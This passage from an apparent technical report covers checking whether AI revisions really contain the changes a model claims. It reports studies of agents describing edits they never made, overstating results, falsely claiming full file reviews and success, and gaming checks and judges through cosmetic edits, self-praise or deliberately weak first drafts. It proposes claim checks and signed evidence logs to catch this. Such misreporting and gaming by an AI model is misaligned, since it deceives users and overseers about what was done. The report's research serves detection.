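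Small edits were also poorly suited to the tasks, many of which involved reorganising the whole document. Splitting, merging and classifying content were significantly harder than local text changes for GPT-5.2, the only model analysed this way.

### When to edit and when to rewrite

These results suggest a working rule: edit locally when the fault is confined to a span, and rewrite when it lies in the structure or the central claim. The reasoning behind it is simple. Let $s$ be the share of a document's statements that are wrong. Suppose local editing corrects a share $l$ of them and harms nothing else, while rewriting corrects a larger share $r$ but breaks a share $b$ of the sound statements. Rewriting then leaves fewer errors when

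$$(r-l)s > b(1-s), \quad\text{or}\quad s > \frac{b}{b+r-l}.$$

If local editing corrects 70% of the wrong statements and breaks none of the correct ones, while rewriting corrects 95% but breaks 15% of the correct ones, rewriting leaves fewer errors when more than 37.5% of the original statements are wrong. If rewriting breaks only 5%, the threshold falls to about 17%. These rates are hypothetical, and the calculation counts every error equally, although one false central claim can matter more than several misplaced details.

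The research reports and the agents' notes fit the rule well. The feedback on each report concerned one point, so rewriting the whole report risked damaging a lot of sound text for a small gain. In the notes, each new lesson affected only a few items.

The StreamSum results fit the rule only if it is based on how far a fault spreads. Under a rule based on the type of fact, numbers would get local repair, but rewriting did better for numbers too. The *EditPropBench* cases also show that a critique's wording is a poor guide to how far the fault spreads. A request to change one number looks like a local edit, but it may require changes in 16 places. In a long paper, those could still be local edits if the editor finds them all.

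A developer should therefore have the model or a person list every statement that depends on the corrected fact before choosing a method. None of these experiments tested that step. The poor results from planning show that an incomplete list can do harm, so the search for dependent statements should continue during the edit.

DELEGATE-52 shows the rule's main weakness. Reorganising a document usually calls for a rewrite, but the rewrite can corrupt parts that nobody asked to change. Someone has to compare the rewritten content with the original, especially if the document is long or will go through many rounds of revision.

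The original critique of the medical summary can be addressed with three local edits. But if a corrected trial report showed that the treatment lengthened hospital stays, the summary's main claim would be false. It would then be safer to write a new summary from the corrected report, as long as the instructions still require the side effects to be included.

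## Checking that a claimed change is in the output

However a model revises a text, it usually ends by describing its changes, and a busy user may read only the description. In *Agent claim changed file but didn't*, a post on the forum of the AI code editor Cursor, an agent listed five changes to a test file, including new tests and a major restructuring. When the user replied that the file looked the same, the agent checked its editing tool's output and found only a small change to the imports, the lines that load other code. A program could have compared that output with the list before the user saw either.

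### The check, step by step

A claim check makes this comparison automatically. In the medical example, the model rewords the summary and announces that it has added the sample size, given the absolute figures and removed the claim about saving lives. The check has five steps:

1. Split the announcement into single claims. Here there are three. A vague claim such as "improved the accuracy" needs a more specific wording before anything can test it.
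2. Compute the real diff from the two texts, ignoring the model's description. It contains 13 word substitutions, such as "therapy" for "treatment".
3. Match each claim to a changed passage. The claims about the sample size and the absolute figures have no match, because the revision contains no new number. The claim about saving lives matches the change to the last sentence.
4. Test whether each matched change does what the model claims. The last sentence now calls the therapy "life-saving", so this claim fails too.
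5. Return the failed claims with the evidence: the revision doesn't mention 84 patients or a fall from 10 days to 6, and it still says that the treatment saves lives.

The model can respond to the last step by making the changes or by withdrawing the claims. Withdrawing the claims makes the announcement honest but leaves the summary as bad as before. The system should therefore check every point in the critique, including those the model doesn't claim to have addressed.

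The check should also match each changed passage to a claim that explains it. This would catch changes that nobody requested or announced, such as a deleted sentence about side effects.

Diffing saved copies of the text is safer than relying on a log of the conversation. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, lists edits made outside the chat log as a source of false alarms.

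### What code can settle

The check involves three separate questions:

| Question | Answer for the reworded summary | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did anything change? | Yes, 13 words | Ordinary code |
| Is the claimed change present? | No | Code for numbers and exact phrases, a model or a person for meaning |
| Does the change answer the critique? | No | Tests for programs, a model judge or a person for most prose |

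A claimed change can be in the output and still not answer the critique. If the model wrote that side effects occurred in 84 patients, a search for "84" would find a match, but the summary would still lack the sample size and would contain a new error.

Some claims can't be checked from the text alone. If a model says it compared every figure with the trial report, only a record of what it read can confirm this. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested such claims by asking 12 models to review sets of files. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. Agents missed at least one file in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 53% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have covered everything, and in another 28% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete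 review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

### A changed line and a repaired fault

One shortcut in code review is to treat a comment as resolved once the lines it refers to have changed. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, compared this rule with running tests on 441 artificial revision histories of small Python programs. Each history started with a reviewer's comment, and a hidden set of six or seven tests checked whether each later version still had the fault.

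The changed-line rule accepted all 194 cosmetic edits. Overall, it marked the fault as fixed in 73% of the versions that still contained it. It also missed 41 real fixes because the programmer had left the original line alone and added code around it. These figures depend on the mix of edits Alenezi chose, so they don't show how often the rule would fail in real projects.

Tests did much better, but only when there were enough of them:

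| Tests per comment | Remaining faults declared fixed |
|---|---|
| 1 (the reviewer's own example) | 37% |
| 2 | 21% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 4 | 6% |
| 5 | 3% |

In one case, a reviewer points out that a function accepts −3 when it should accept only positive numbers. A programmer then blocks negative numbers but not zero, so the function passes a test with −3 even though the fault is only partly fixed. When the reviewer's example was the only test, the check accepted every partial fix in the experiment.

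The tests in the table came from the same hidden set used to decide the right answer, an advantage no real checker has. When an AI agent wrote three tests from only the comment and the original code, the error rate was 13%, so a critique and the original code can be enough to produce useful tests. But the hidden tests and a second, independently written set gave different results on 7% of the versions, mainly where the comment was ambiguous, and no checker can settle what an ambiguous comment meant.

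A later edit can also undo a fix. Checking only until the first success caught none of the faults that came back, while running three tests on every version caught 80%. This suggests repeating earlier checks after each round of revision, especially since models often break requirements they had already met.

If a system retries until a revision passes the check, each retry is another chance for a bad revision to be accepted. Suppose the check wrongly accepts 11% of bad revisions and its errors are independent. If a model has five attempts and every revision is bad, the check would still accept one $1 - 0.89^5 \approx 44\%$ of the time.

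### Pull requests that describe missing changes

Gong and colleagues looked for mismatches in 23,247 pull requests that five AI agents had written for GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. All the requests were closed, meaning the project's maintainers had either accepted them into the code or turned them down.

The researchers gave each request a score between 0 and 1:

$$s = 0.3\,s_s + 0.4\,s_f + 0.3\,s_t.$$

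Here $s_s$ measures whether the description's length suits the amount of changed code. $s_f$ measures whether the kinds of file it mentions, such as tests, changed. $s_t$ measures whether its wording suits the type of task, such as a bug fix. To set a threshold, two of the researchers labelled 600 requests as aligned, partly aligned or misaligned, with strong agreement. They counted a score below 0.61 as a severe mismatch, which gave the overall rate of 1.7%, or 406 requests.

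This score is only a rough screen because it doesn't check individual claims. A description of a bug fix and new tests can score well if the agent changed some code and a test file, even if the bug is still there. In the labelled sample, about a quarter of the requests it flagged weren't misaligned.

GPT-5.2 drafted eight categories of mismatch, which two annotators refined and then used to classify 432 partly or wholly misaligned requests by hand. Of these requests, 45.4% described changes the agent never made, 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained placeholder or generic text. The overall rate of mismatch ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

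Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the severely mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others. However, Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched requests, and maintainers accepted only 3.4% of those. Without Copilot, the gap narrows to about 62% versus 82%. The difference persisted after adjusting for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but it doesn't show that false descriptions cause rejection. An agent that abandons a task halfway may leave both a misleading description and code that nobody wants. Gong and colleagues recommend that reviewers first check whether the diff is empty.

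Accepted requests with a severe mismatch took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. A few very slow requests probably explain much of this gap. The paper's breakdown by agent covers 112 of the 115 accepted mismatches, and those 112 averaged only about 34 hours.

### Why a high average can hide a false claim

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, reached a more reassuring conclusion from the same public dataset. They used four measures of similarity to compare descriptions with diffs in 24,014 requests from agents and 5,081 from people. One measure used CodeBERT, a model that turns text and code into lists of numbers that tend to be similar when the meanings are similar. On that measure, agents averaged 0.94 and people 0.93, out of a maximum of 1.

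The study included only requests that maintainers had merged, which excludes most of the mismatches that Gong and colleagues found. Each measure also gave a description a single score, which can hide a false claim. Suppose a description makes ten claims, nine scoring 0.94 and a false one scoring 0.50. If the score were a simple average, it would be 0.90, which is unremarkable in this dataset.

Averaging over thousands of requests hides even more. If 1.7% of the descriptions scored 0.50 instead of 0.94, the overall mean would fall by less than 0.01. Similarity scores are also poor at detecting opposites, because "added the sample size" and "removed the sample size" are about the same subject and use nearly the same words.

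*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) found that agents described individual commits (the saved steps within a pull request) slightly better than people did, but described whole pull requests slightly worse. The score for whole pull requests compared the description with the commit messages instead of the code, so making the same false claim in both would raise an agent's score.

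### Real edits that don't do what the model says

Agents look much less honest when each claim is checked separately. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the record of what the agent had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports.

Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Only 4% misreported which actions the agent had taken, while 69% overstated what the work had achieved, so the 37% figure doesn't mean that agents invent edits in that share of their reports. In one case, an agent raised a service's default limit from 100 to 20,000 search results and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The edit was real, but the page still requested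 100 results each time. A diff would have confirmed the edit, but someone would have had to run the search to find the problem.

Small tasks may give agents less opportunity to overstate their work. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent setups simple coding jobs with a shortcut that looked like a finished solution. In 12 runs, most setups never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done.

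A claim can also be true of an earlier version but not of the final one. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. A claim check should therefore always use the text the user will receive.

Yang and colleagues built a detector in which GPT-6 Astra extracts each checkable claim and compares it with the record, guided by their list of common problems. They tested it on 2,356 claims, along with a simpler method that asked the same model to find unfaithful claims.

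| Method | False or unsupported claims found | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-by-claim detector | 87% | 91% |
| Simple request | 60% | 79% |

In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling, which loads more items as the user moves down the page, but the page had a "Load more" button. The detector caught the difference and the simple request missed it. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from going through the claims one at a time and how much from the list of problems.

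The detector also flagged 2.2% of the sound claims. If these errors are independent, a report with six sound claims has about a 13% chance of at least one false alarm. A system that returns failed claims to the model should therefore let it answer with evidence. Otherwise, the system may push the model to change something that was already right.

### Superficial fixes in user-feedback data

Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave human annotators instructions that cover almost exactly the problem in this report. Under the heading "Superficial Fix", they describe an answer that includes a claim that the requested change was made, although the content is the same or still falls short. Annotators had to mark such answers as failures, along with answers that ignored the feedback, followed only part of it or badly damaged something else. The paper gives only an overall success rate, without a separate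 count of superficial fixes.

On complaints from real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 70% of cases without seeing the complaint and in 89% when shown it. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 26% and 53%. Even when shown the complaint, the two models failed in 11% and 47% of cases, and an unknown share of these failures were superficial fixes.

These rates come from a model judge whose agreement with human annotators was 0.81 for planted faults but only 0.24 for real complaints, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The judge received an explanation of exactly how to fix each planted fault, while real complaints often indicated only that something was wrong. A critique that includes the required result is therefore easier to check as well as easier to follow.

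The wording of the judge's question also matters. In a further experiment, the researchers took answers that still contained the planted fault after one revision without feedback and had Gemini revise them again, with or without the feedback. Asked which answer was better, the judge chose the version revised without feedback 57% of the time and the version revised with it 29% of the time. Even when only the version revised with feedback had fixed the fault, the judge chose it in just 34% of 123 cases. The question in a claim check should therefore be whether a particular fault is gone.

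### Judges that trust a confident ending

A confident claim of success can mislead a judge model as well as a user. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents that said they had completed a task, such as issuing a refund, when the database showed they hadn't. Five judge models read transcripts and tried to tell these false successes from real ones.

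Advani measured the judges by AUROC, the chance that a judge finds a random false success more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even when given the full task requirements. Judges scored transcripts with confident completion language 0.27 to 0.36 higher for "completed", whether or not the task had been completed.

A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on new tasks. It works partly by learning the wording these agents use when they falsely claim success, so a model could probably evade it by changing its wording. The classifier may help choose which cases a person should read, but it can't confirm that a refund exists.

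Advani tried hiding the announcement by removing the closing message and, separately, everything the agent had written, but the judges still scored no higher than 0.65. They could not see the final database directly. A judge of a revised document is better placed because it can read the finished text. Advani's judges also all date from 2025 or earlier, and results from GPT-6 Astra suggest that newer models are better at checking claims against records.

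### Using the check to choose training examples

Developers can also use a check to decide which revisions a model should learn from. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) tried an early version of this idea on summaries of Reddit posts in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*. For each of 100 summaries, a person wrote feedback and a version of GPT-3 produced 20 revisions. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on the revision of each summary that a similarity model scored as closest in meaning to the feedback.

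The chosen revisions incorporated at least one point from the feedback 72% of the time, compared with 15% for revisions written without the feedback. But choosing by similarity to the feedback can fail when the feedback is to delete something. If the critique is to drop the claim about saving lives, a summary that still mentions saving lives may be the closest match.

In a larger study with 5,000 training summaries, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, replaced similarity with a direct question. They asked a model whether the new text incorporated the feedback, and used its probability of answering yes as the score:

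$$R = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})}.$$

They averaged this over five wordings of the question and kept the best of five revisions. Human evaluators then compared the chosen revision with one picked at random:

| Selection method | Better than a random choice |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the feedback | 48% |
| Model's answer to the question | 56% |
| Longest revision | 65% |

Picking the longest revision beat the model's judgement by 9 points. But the evaluators ranked overall quality, so the comparison doesn't show which method best found revisions that followed the feedback, though it does show how easily a filter can select for something else.

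The quality of the filter determines what the model learns. Suppose 44% of revisions fully address the critique, as in the work by Yen and colleagues, and the filter keeps all of them. If it also keeps 73% of the failures, as Alenezi's changed-line rule does, only 52% of the training examples will fully address the critique. If it keeps 11% of the failures, as Alenezi's three tests do, the share rises to 88%.

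Training a model to imitate successful corrections may still teach it the wrong habit. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that some models trained this way learned to make no edits, while others did badly because the mistakes in their training examples differed from their own. The paper introduced a method called SCoRe, which instead trains the model on its own answers in two stages and shapes the reward to encourage real correction.

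A reward for progress can take a form such as

$$r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the first and second answers and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0 and $\alpha$ is 2. Correcting a wrong answer then earns 3, keeping a right one earns 1, and a cosmetic revision of a wrong answer earns nothing. Spoiling a right answer costs 2.

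Small models may correct themselves too rarely to learn much from a reward that depends only on full success. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) found that when Llama 3.2 1B's second attempt was still wrong, it was identical to the first 99% of the time. The paper's method, CoCoS, rewards the model when its second program passes even one more test than the first, and penalizes it when the second program makes more mistakes.

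In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained the critic instead of the model that revises. The revising model wrote five revisions for each critique, and the critic's reward was the share of them that a judge preferred to the draft. With Llama 3 8B as the critic and GPT-4 as the judge, this share rose from 76% to 84% on new prompts. Revised answers also became more accurate on tasks with known solutions, so the improvement wasn't only stylistic. But the reward doesn't depend on whether a revision did what the critique asked, so a critique that prompts general polishing can get as high a reward as one that gets a false claim removed.

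### Passing a check without fixing the fault

Any check that looks at only part of the problem leaves a way to pass without solving it, and training can teach a model to find that way. Here are some possible examples from the medical summary:

| What the check looks for | An edit that passes | A stronger check |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference from the draft | "Therapy" replaces "treatment" | Look for each requested change |
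| The number 84 | "Side effects occurred in 84 patients" | Ask how many patients took part |
| No use of "saves lives" | "The therapy is life-saving" | Ask whether the text makes any claim about deaths |
| A matching edit for every claim | The model claims only that it "revised the wording" | Check every point in the critique |
| All three requests met | The side-effect sentence disappears | Also check what should stay the same |

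Rewards for progress can also be gamed. A model could write a bad first draft on purpose and then correct it, so developers who use these rewards should monitor the quality of first drafts.

Models have learned to exploit judges. Yang and colleagues report that in Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict how software would respond to an agent's actions began adding assurances of success to its predictions. This raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate. In another project they cite, SALMON, an assistant started adding notes that called its own answers helpful or perfect. The SALMON researchers responded with a rule against self-assessment.

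Keeping some tests hidden makes this harder, as long as the feedback doesn't reveal them. The system can also protect its evidence. *Assay* (2026) describes a tool that blocks a code change unless it comes with recent, reviewed evidence. It keeps the evidence in a signed log, and the agent never sees the signing key when a separate process runs its commands. This makes records hard for the agent to forge, but it doesn't make a weak test more reliable. For prose, a person can read a random sample of the revisions that passed and count how many still contain the fault. If that share rises during training while the pass rate improves, the model is probably learning to satisfy the check without fixing the fault.
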